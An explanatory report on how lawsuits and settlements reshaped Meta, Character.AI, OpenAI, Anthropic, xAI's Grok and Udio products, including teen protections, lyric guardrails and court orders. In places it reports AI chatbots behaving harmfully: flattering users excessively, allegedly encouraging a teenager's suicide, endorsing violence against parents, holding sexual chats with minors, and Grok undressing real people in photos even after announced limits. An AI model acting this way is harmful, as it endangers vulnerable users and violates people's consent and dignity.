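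The order is also hard to apply in only one state, because Meta would have to work out which users are in New Mexico, probably from their internet addresses. The judge told Meta to ask for proof of age from users it believes are under 13, but the federal children's privacy law restricts collecting their data even to check their age.

### What the payments cost Meta

Meta made a net profit of about $60.5 billion in 2025.

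| Payment | Amount | Share of 2025 profit | Time Meta needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, both awards | $942 million | 1.6% | Under 6 days |
| States, guaranteed | $12 billion | 20% | About 72 days |
| States, if all the rivals join | $17.1 billion | 28% | About 103 days |

The settlement costs Meta less than the table suggests because it pays in instalments. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, puts California's guaranteed share at about $153.6 million a year. That implies roughly ten yearly payments of $1.2 billion to all the signers combined, each equal to about a week of Meta's profit. At an interest rate of 10%, the guaranteed payments are worth about $8.6 billion today.

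Tax deductions reduce Meta's cost further. The states must report at least half of the money as restitution and remediation, which Meta can generally deduct, unlike a penalty. If Meta deducts half of the guaranteed $12 billion at the 21% federal rate, it saves about $1.3 billion.

Jain called the sum "a rounding error". New Mexico's result supports the view that the states could have asked for much more. Its two awards come to about $440 per resident, while the places that signed are guaranteed about $42 per resident. At New Mexico's rate, the signers would have collected about $125 billion, or two years of Meta's profit.

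However, the states were comparing a certain payment with verdicts they had not yet won. An appeals court may still reduce New Mexico's awards. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts expect a reduction in the separate $25 billion penalty that New Mexico won over Cambridge Analytica. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) defends the deal as a compromise in which no party gets everything it wanted.

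A larger sum would not necessarily have produced a safer product. Like any money owed for past conduct, the guaranteed instalments stay the same whether Instagram harms more or fewer teenagers next year, so they don't affect the redesign condition. The extra $5 billion depends only on what Meta's rivals do.

The new limits could cost Meta almost as much as the payments. Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion in advertising revenue from American users aged 13 to 17 in 2022. If the limits cut that revenue by a quarter, Meta would lose $1 billion a year. The loss might be much smaller, since most teenagers don't reach two hours a day and advertisers might pay more for the remaining time.

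Other lawsuits could still change Meta's calculation, because the settlement ends the claims of the states that signed but not those of individuals and school districts. Meta could still have to pay for each future injury, and a jury may learn that it had safer settings available all along. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying "to stop the bleeding" from these suits and predicted that it would fail.

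The states may spend the money much as they like. PPC Land describes a list of permitted uses, including the national suicide and crisis hotline, but no required uses. Lawrence compared this with the tobacco settlement, whose money went partly to things like police gymnasiums.

### Objections over privacy and speech

EFF's main objection is that the age checks cover everyone. Adults gain no new privacy protection from the settlement, yet they must accept an age assessment or risk being treated as teenagers. EFF thinks this endangers anonymity, because people may have to give up more personal information to read or post. Meta must also keep monitoring adult accounts for signs that a user is a minor.

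The states' best reply is that limits for teenagers fail without a check on age. Children could easily avoid TikTok's separate version for them by entering a false birth date. The settlement also requires Meta and its vendors to delete data collected only for age checks, and it forbids using retained data for advertising. EFF points out that the settlement does not define the "reasonable" time allowed for deletion. Meta can also keep some data about the age-check method used for as long as it needs that data to detect cheating.

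Meta may keep some data from children under 13 to train the model that detects them. ComplexDiscovery reports that the states gave up their child-privacy claims over this data. The states' waiver does not bind the FTC, which also enforces the children's privacy law.

The parental controls raise a different privacy problem. A teenager who wants looser limits has to link their account to a parent's, and the parent can then see the usernames of the teenager's contacts, including people who message the teenager. EFF also argues that the time limits treat all use as frivolous, though teenagers organise campaigns and do schoolwork on these apps. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital-rights group, told Fortune that more choice for families was beneficial, but the age checks and blanket limits on teenagers threatened privacy and free expression.

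EFF worries that the settlement could restrict speech by turning some of Meta's own content policies into promises that states can enforce. Meta has removed information about abortion medication under its rules on restricted goods, and posts about breast cancer under its nudity rules. The settlement would let an attorney general accuse Meta of showing teenagers too much of this material. Meta might find it easier to remove more posts than to defend each one, and EFF thinks Meta has given up the First Amendment defences it could otherwise have used.

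The clauses limit this danger somewhat because they refer to Meta's own standards, so a state cannot use them to add a banned topic. They do not stop a state from demanding a stricter reading of the existing rules. Cooper has the opposite objection, that relying on Meta's standards lets the company decide what counts as harmful.

### The feed that stays on

The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta makes its money by holding young people's attention, so it can change individual features while its incentive stays the same. Meta must remind teenagers every 90 days that they can choose a chronological feed, but Cooper says evidence from these lawsuits and others shows that very few users change such settings, and she would have changed the default instead. Jain and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, also criticise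 the settlement for leaving infinite scroll in place.

Default settings matter a great deal, so this is probably the settlement's biggest weakness as a design remedy. A trial might not have corrected it, though. The federal judge had already barred some of the design claims under Section 230, and Meta could have argued on appeal that choosing which posts to show is protected speech. Even Biedscheid, who was willing to order many changes, ordered none to the recommendations. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, supports the settlement's approach and says that muted notifications, hidden likes and the option of another feed will help reduce compulsive use.

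### The first features, December 2026

Instagram announced that the first changes would arrive in December, with more in 2027. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an option for teenagers to turn off recommendations and see only posts from accounts they follow, newest first, in the main feed, the short-video feed or both. Parents who supervise an account can make this the default. Teenagers who have opted out can still open the algorithmic feed.

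The first settlement instalment was due by September 26, and the next is due on January 15, 2027. Each state has to enter its own consent judgment before it receives any money. New Mexico's order still had no start date when Meta announced its appeal. The settlement's first measurable limit on age-check errors applies from late August 2027. Until then, Meta can comply even if many teenagers keep the adult accounts they opened with a false birth date.

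## Changes AI companies made while being sued

Meta's night-time block clearly came from its settlement with the states, which specifies the hours. Character.AI and OpenAI announced most of their changes on their own blogs while families were suing them. The only evidence on whether the suits caused those changes is the dates, the companies' explanations and a few outside tests.

### Character.AI's first safety changes

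Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died that February. She argued that the company was strictly liable for foreseeable harm to minors and had designed the app negligently (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). On the day she filed, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters (eWeek, *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*).

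Engineers can't have built those changes in a day, so the work began before she filed. The prospect of a suit may still have prompted it, because companies often hear of a claim weeks before it is filed, from the family's lawyers or from reporters asking for comment.

Two Texas families sued that December, saying that a chatbot had described killing one's parents as a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Three days later, the company announced a separate language model for teenagers, which it hoped to steer away from certain replies, CBS News reported. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into the company the same day. The families had asked for a shutdown until the company dealt with the dangers, and Ars Technica's *Character.AI steps up teen safety after bots allegedly caused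 suicide, self-harm* adds that they wanted the existing model destroyed.

Parents still had no clear way to find out whether their teenager used the app, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). In March 2025 Character.AI began offering parents a weekly email listing the time their teenager had spent on the app and the characters the teenager talked to most. The email left out the conversations, and the teenager had to switch it on.

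These protections depended on the birth date a user typed in, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users could easily enter a false one. Removing individual characters also did little, because Common Sense Media had no trouble finding similar ones.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that by November 25 it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day and lower the limit to zero. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. The company also promised a system to estimate users' ages, with face scans and identity documents as a fallback, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

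This went far beyond the earlier changes because it took the app's main feature away from a whole group of users. The company probably lost users as a result. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the earlier protections had already driven away much of the under-18 audience and that he expected to lose more.

Several other pressures had built up by then. In September, the FTC had opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots, including Character.AI's, and more families had sued. Journalists kept finding disturbing characters, including one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that continued to flirt with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Earlier the same week, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes.

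The company gave somewhat inconsistent explanations for the ban. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators but never mentioned the lawsuits, as Futurism's *Scratch That* points out. Anand told Mashable that the ban was not a response to specific safety concerns and was "the right thing to do" (CCStartup carries the interview). A company facing a jury has good reason not to say that lawsuits prompted a redesign, so its silence about them is weak evidence that they had no influence.

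Anand also mentioned OpenAI's recent admission that ChatGPT could become unpredictable in long conversations. OpenAI published the admission on the day a family sued it over their son's death, so that suit may have influenced another company's design.

### OpenAI after the Raine suit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which they say encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. It later told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

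| Date | What OpenAI did | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long chats and promised parental controls | The Raines sued; 44 attorneys general had just written to chatbot companies |
| September 2 | Said it would send some distressed users to a slower model that reasons before it answers | Press coverage of the suit |
| September 16 | Announced a system to predict users' ages | The FTC inquiry had begun; bereaved parents testified in the Senate that day |
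| September 29 | Launched parental controls | A California bill on companion chatbots awaited the governor's signature |
| October 27 | Published test results for a retrained GPT-5 | The governor had signed the bill |
| December 18 | Adopted written principles for how ChatGPT should treat teenagers | Seven more suits had arrived in November |
| January 20, 2026 | Began rolling out age prediction | The California law had taken effect on January 1 |
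| February 13, 2026 | Removed the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | Several suits blamed GPT-4o |

The parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as memory. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. The December principles cover users aged 13 to 17 and are part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

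On the day of the suit, OpenAI wrote that recent cases of people turning to ChatGPT in a crisis had led it to explain its plans sooner than it had intended. A week later it said the work was already under way. Two changes it made before any family had sued it over a suicide give this some support. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much, and in early August it began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

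OpenAI delivered the parental controls 34 days after the Raines filed. The idea probably predated the suit, but the suit may well have affected the timing of the release. The age-prediction announcement is harder to attribute to litigation because it came hours before Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to senators. Not every change that autumn was a restriction. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users* reports that OpenAI updated ChatGPT for people in distress while reaffirming that it would let adults generate erotic content.

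OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o may not have been a response to the suits, though it looks like the most dramatic one because the Raines and several later plaintiffs blamed that model. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, 19 days before the Raines sued. It restored the model for paying customers within days because users protested, some of them deeply attached to it. When OpenAI removed it again in February, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. AI companies routinely retire old models, partly to free up computing power. The suits may have made OpenAI less willing to give in to a second round of protests, but that is a guess.

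### Meta suspends its characters before trial

Meta runs its own AI characters on Instagram, Facebook and its other apps. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the examples in the guidelines inaccurate and removed them. In October it announced controls, due early the next year, that would let parents block the characters and see summaries of what their teenagers discussed with them.

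On January 23, 2026, Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant. The company said parents had asked for more insight and control. The announcement came days before jury selection in the Los Angeles trial and less than two weeks before New Mexico's trial began.

Meta may have timed the suspension because it expected jurors to hear about its chatbots. It may also simply have been late with its parental controls, which its published plan had scheduled for those same weeks. Meta called the suspension temporary, and no order required it at the time. The judge in New Mexico restricted the company's chatbots that August, so a court order requires at least some of the limits in that state.

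### What the dates can prove

The Raine suit came after the first removal of GPT-4o and the break reminders, so it did not cause them. A change that appears on the day of a suit, or three days after it, must have been in preparation beforehand, though the threat of the suit could have prompted the company to start the work.

Dates are much weaker evidence that a suit did cause a change. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI and Character.AI faced new suits, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing, state legislation and a run of hostile news stories, and each contributed to the others. Garcia's written testimony to the Senate cited her complaint and Character.AI's motion to dismiss, and included both as exhibits (Garcia (2025)). Without her suit, senators would have had less evidence and might not have held the hearing. Researchers studying the Ford Pinto also had difficulty separating the effect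 of lawsuits from that of other pressures.

The FTC sent the same questions to seven companies that September, but only Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors that autumn, so the inquiry alone can't explain the ban. Character.AI had faced more suits over children than the other AI developers, but it also depended more on role play with invented characters, which made it the obvious target for every kind of critic. California's new law doesn't explain the ban either. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind minors to take breaks, but it lets minors keep chatting.

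Internal records would be better evidence than dates of why a company changed its product. An email in which a manager asked staff to release a change before a hearing, or to remove a feature by trial because the lawyers wanted it gone, would show the reason. Plaintiffs can demand such records, but most people see them only if a case reaches a courtroom.

### Tests before and after

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its retrained GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version it replaced. OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the guidelines and built the automatic grader. It deliberately picked hard cases, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. Still, JURIST cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. If it mishandled 1% of them, that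 would be 12,000 people a week.

An outside comparison showed no improvement, though it covered an earlier change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave the same 120 prompts, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and drugs, to GPT-4o and the first version of GPT-5. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful (43%) and 63 of GPT-5's (53%). The difference of 11 answers could easily be due to chance. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and that the test predated its October improvements. Both objections are fair, so the two comparisons don't contradict each other.

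Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, tested the new parental controls and got around them within minutes by logging out and opening another account. OpenAI's age prediction addresses that weakness because it doesn't rely on the teenager's cooperation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that at one point the system was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. Meta's settlement would not allow a purchased age check to have that error rate.

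In 2025, two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, ran the largest test of Character.AI. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking with 50 characters through accounts registered to children and logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The company had already introduced its teenage model and the weekly email, so those changes had not solved the problem. The groups had no matching test from before December 2024, so their work does not show whether the app had improved.

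After Character.AI's ban, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, told parents that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended chats. That is the rule for accounts that Character.AI knows belong to minors. Researchers could find out what the ban achieved by repeating the 50-hour test, if they also opened accounts as teenagers pretending to be 18.

### How a suit presses on a company before judgment

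Character.AI first tried to end Garcia's case by arguing that its chatbots' words are protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument for the time being and let the wrongful death suit proceed (The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025)). She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app, according to Law360. The company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as FIRE notes, and Meta was in the same position with its Section 230 defence. Character.AI therefore had to prepare for a trial set for November 2026.

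A ruling like this raises p, the chance that a harm leads to a payment, in the redesign condition. Other companies can also read the ruling, or a law firm's summary such as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Because the judge let only the design claims count as product claims, a developer could conclude that a jury was likely to examine age limits and parental controls.

Documents disclosed in a lawsuit can hurt a company before any verdict. In late January 2026, filings in New Mexico's case against Meta became public. Reuters reported that, according to the filings, Meta's safety staff had objected to letting minors use AI companions capable of sexual conversation, and Mark Zuckerberg had resisted tighter limits. Meta said the state had picked its evidence selectively. At the trial, an expert witness for New Mexico described internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to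 guard against child sexual exploitation in about two-thirds of attempts, and against suicide and self-harm in more than half. Meta replied that it had never released the product it was testing. If so, the tests worked as intended, but the public learned of them only because of the suit.

A trial date forces both sides to estimate what losing would cost, and it sets the day when executives may have to testify. A company that wants to tell jurors it has already dealt with a danger needs to make the change before then. OpenAI made its changes even though the Raines, who sued in a California state court, may be able to use them as evidence. This fits the California Supreme Court's prediction in *Ault* that mass producers would improve their products even if the improvements could be used against them in court.

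### What the January 2026 settlements leave unknown

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas. Google was a defendant because it had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and had hired the founders. According to the Florida filing, the parties had reached "a mediated settlement in principle" (Dawn (2026)). The court dismissed the Florida case and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it.

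Nobody disclosed the terms of the settlement. Almost a week later, Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The statement may reflect the lawyers' honest opinion, or the settlement may have required it.

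The settlement amount is secret, so other families, rival developers and insurers can't use it to estimate d, the payment for each harm. Outsiders also don't know who paid. If Google covered most of the sum, the cost fell largely on a company that did not run the app. Outsiders also can't tell whether the settlement includes terms about conduct. The ban on open-ended chat came more than two months before the settlement, but the settlement may have made it a contractual duty. In that case, only the families could enforce the duty, and only they would know if the company broke it.

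Settling also ended the best early chance for an appeals court to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, and it kept any internal records the plaintiffs had obtained out of a public trial. Families have good reasons to settle, since they get certain payment years sooner and strangers don't read their child's messages aloud in court. The settlements did not end Character.AI's legal trouble, because Kentucky's attorney general sued the company the day after the filing.

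### Minimal repairs?

Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents several of the families, called the ban on open-ended chat a "good first step". But she said it fit the industry's usual pattern, in which companies launch worldwide and "then make minimal product changes after harming scores of young people". She thought there should have been an age limit from the start. She told Bloomberg Law that the ban did not change the incentives, because the features that foster dependence remain for adults, who can be vulnerable too. Garcia said the age checks meant little unless the company explained how they would work.

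Jain also pointed out that the company had not dealt with the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had come to depend on a character. A design change that protects new users may hurt those already attached to one.

Character.AI answered that its steps were "more conservative than our peers", and Anand said a user backlash would not change the decision. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represented the families, praised Character.AI, saying that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, compared the ban to film and video-game ratings, where an industry sets its own limits. She thought the existing suits would continue because the change could not undo past harm.

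"Minimal" describes a weekly email that a teenager has to switch on, but not a ban on the main activity for every known minor, especially if Anand was right that milder steps had already driven many of them away. Jain's point about adults is stronger. The ban reduced the number of vulnerable users but left the product the same for everyone else, including any teenager who passes for 18.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

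Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Character.AI said it would shut the app down if nobody offered to keep it running.

Character.AI's accounts suggest that it failed mainly because its computing costs exceeded its revenue, rather than because of the lawsuits. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million in a month (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). It would have lost money even with no legal or staff costs. The company itself said that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's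 Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

The suits did more damage through investors. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, Anand's successor as chief executive. Adams said that lawsuits and regulators were scaring investors away, and that the company was losing $8–9 million a month and could not survive without them. The ban on open-ended chat is not an obvious cause of the company's financial trouble, since monthly subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million in August 2026 and advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months.

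Character.AI also stopped building its own large models and began adapting freely available ones, which changed the system that users talked to. The company said it did this to save money.

A voluntary change may not last through a bankruptcy sale, because the owner who chose it leaves. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)), which usually means that the buyer does not take over old injury suits. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. The company's standard sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). One $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts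 Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions opposed the sale of Character.AI on November 24. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the app had more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Eight days after the objection, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the app with a bid of just over $32 million, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The states' objection is probably the best explanation for that exclusion, since the earlier terms lacked it, though a buyer might also prefer not to own children's private chats.

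The exclusion can cover only the accounts that Character.AI recognises as belonging to minors. If a 15-year-old entered an adult's birth date, the new owner may get the account's whole history. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, but the announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

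## Orders and settlements that limit what an AI system may produce or do

Character.AI chose to end open-ended chat for minors, so a new owner could choose to bring it back. Some other AI companies have less freedom, because a court or a settlement has limited what their systems may produce or do. These limits usually name the output or act that must stop and leave the method to the company, which has four options:

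1. It can filter what goes into and comes out of the model, or add a standing instruction, without changing the model itself.
2. It can retrain the model so that it no longer produces the forbidden output.
3. It can remove the feature that produces the output.
4. It can leave the market, by no longer serving the country or website that the order covers.

A company that complies with a requirement to redesign its AI product will try a filter first, because that is usually the cheapest option. Plaintiffs may want more, because the model behind the filter can still produce what the court prohibited.

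### The agreed order on song lyrics

In October 2023 Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic for training its chatbot, Claude, on their lyrics and for letting it reproduce them. They then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (Kaplan, 2024) that the injunction would require Anthropic to keep the guardrails that stop Claude from giving out the publishers' lyrics, and would bar it from training future models on those lyrics.

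The two sides settled the first request themselves, and Judge Eumi Lee signed their agreement on January 2, 2025. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) has three main terms:

- Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to text going into and out of new models and products. It may change them if the changes do not "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails".
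- While the case lasts, the publishers may report in writing that lyrics, or works derived from them, are getting through. Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it will not.
- The publishers can ask the judge for fast intervention, and she can enforce the agreement.

The agreement covers Anthropic's future models. The reporting procedure would also help the publishers in a later dispute, because Anthropic could not claim to be unaware of a failure it had already answered in writing.

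But the agreement sets no maximum failure rate, unlike Meta's settlement over housing ads, and it has no independent auditor, so the publishers have to find the failures themselves. For new products, it covers only "text input and output", so the two sides could disagree about whether it applies to a future version of Claude that sings. It also probably ends with the lawsuit, because it took the place of a preliminary injunction.

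The guardrails existed before the agreement, which made them harder to remove. The lawsuit may still have led Anthropic to strengthen them. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) calls them "after-the-fact" and reports that Claude gave the publishers' investigators exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs still in the case. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic responds that it had long used such guardrails and later strengthened them, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs. The public copy of the publishers' motion redacts much of its discussion of the guardrails, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

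In September 2026 Anthropic added an explicit ban on reproducing copyrighted lyrics to Claude's system instructions. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because days earlier it was reported that two more publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, were suing over lyrics. The instructions also forbid copying characters, logos and album covers, so Anthropic was probably thinking of other copyright claims too. Claude may quote songs first published before 1929, although by 2026 songs from 1929 and 1930 are also free to use under American copyright law.

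### Why the judge would not restrict training

Judge Lee refused the second request, the training ban, in March 2025. The ban would have covered songs beyond the 500 then listed in the complaint, and the publishers own or control millions. She wrote that the "undefined nature of the relief sought here casts a long shadow" over the request, according to MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025). She also worried about enforcing the ban and its burden on Anthropic, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

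A preliminary injunction also requires irreparable harm, which is harm that money could not repair later. The publishers said Claude was damaging their reputation, but most of their evidence came from Claude's outputs, and the judge thought the agreed order already dealt with those. Securing the filter had therefore weakened the publishers' case for a change to training. They also feared losing income from licensing lyrics for AI training, but the judge reasoned that they could recover that loss as damages if other developers were buying such licences (Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*).

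The guardrails have since become evidence in the main dispute. Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude does the copying. The publishers reply that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude produces (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026)). Rule 407, which keeps many later safety measures out of evidence, may not help Anthropic, because it allows such evidence when the parties dispute who had control. A developer could conclude that filtering lyrics creates some legal risk, though less than not filtering them.

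Judge Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026, but did not rule on whether the training was lawful (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026)). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

### When the model itself contains the song

A German court went further than Judge Lee. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine German lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, and that the model did too because it had memorised the lyrics. The court granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left damages for later, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* describes. It also rejected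 OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible, because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics.

A filter can stop ChatGPT from printing a lyric, but the lyric stays in the model's weights, and the Munich Regional Court treated that as a copy. Only retraining, a new model or a licence would deal with the stored copy. The court accepted that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer might combine internal rules, filters, licences and retraining of later versions.

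OpenAI may never have to test that reading, because the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI*). The first court also pointed to a Hungarian case then before the European Union's top court, which could decide some of the same questions. At trial the parties disputed whether newer versions of ChatGPT still infringed (JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*). If the newer versions do not infringe, OpenAI could comply by retiring old models, which it already does.

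Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in Britain over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim that the generator's outputs infringed copyright, partly because Stability had already blocked the prompts that produced them. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store the photographs. The judge found that early versions had infringed Getty's trade marks by putting imitations of its watermark on some images, but called this finding "extremely limited in scope".

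### Grok and photographs of real people

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot, Grok. People used it to undress real women and children in photographs, and posted the results on X, Musk's social network. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were too slow.

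On March 26, 2026, an Amsterdam judge banned Grok from generating images that undress Netherlands residents without their explicit consent, and from producing sexual images of children there. X may not offer Grok while any breach continues. Both companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The penalty is €100,000 for each day of breach, up to €10 million. The cap applies separately to each of three companies, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026).

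The daily penalty stops growing once the companies fix Grok, which gives them a reason to fix it. The total reaches the cap after 100 days of breach, and that reason then disappears unless Offlimits goes back to court for a higher penalty.

The ban depends on where the person in a photograph lives and whether they agreed, and Grok cannot determine either from the photograph. Offlimits (2026) therefore argues that xAI must switch the function off everywhere. xAI could instead try to check consent and residence, but a user could lie about both. A national order may change the product worldwide because the company cannot tell whom the order protects. New Mexico's restrictions on Meta's chatbots are easier to limit to one state, since they depend on where the user is.

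There is good reason to doubt a company's claim that such a filter works. After X announced limits on Grok's image editing in mid-January, Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues, and Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. Later that month it did so for 29 of 43. In court, xAI said it had taken effective measures, but Offlimits presented a video, made shortly before the hearing, of Grok generating a nude person (Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*).

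Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since the ruling, so it is unclear whether Grok changed. The written confirmation goes to Offlimits, and the reported terms do not require outside testing. Repeating the Reuters prompts from several countries would test whether Grok changed and whether xAI limited any fix to the Netherlands.

### Songs that users could no longer download

Udio turns a written request into a song. The three largest record companies sued it in 2024 for training on their recordings. Universal settled in October 2025, and it and Udio announced a licensed subscription service for 2026. Until then, Udio's existing service would keep users' songs inside a "walled garden" and add filtering and fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from its sound (Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*).

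Udio disabled downloads on October 30 without warning, according to PPC Land's *Udio settles copyright lawsuit, partners with Universal Music Group*. Users could still make songs but could not take them elsewhere, even songs they had paid to create. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that after users protested, Udio gave them 48 hours to save their past work.

Udio's removal of downloads is one of the clearest cases of a lawsuit changing an AI product. Udio tied the change to the settlement, and every user who wanted a file noticed it. A filter can catch songs that copy a recording, but the labels also objected to original-sounding songs that compete with theirs. Removing downloads protects the labels from those songs too, because users cannot move them from Udio to Spotify.

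Udio's users bore most of the loss when it removed downloads, although they had not been parties to the case. Some could move to a rival, Suno, which Universal was still suing. In November 2025 Suno settled with Warner, another of the three record companies. It promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026 and to allow downloads only from paid accounts. Replacing the models would be a deeper change than removing downloads, but Suno agreed to it in a deal that also gave it a licence.

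### Leaving a website or a country

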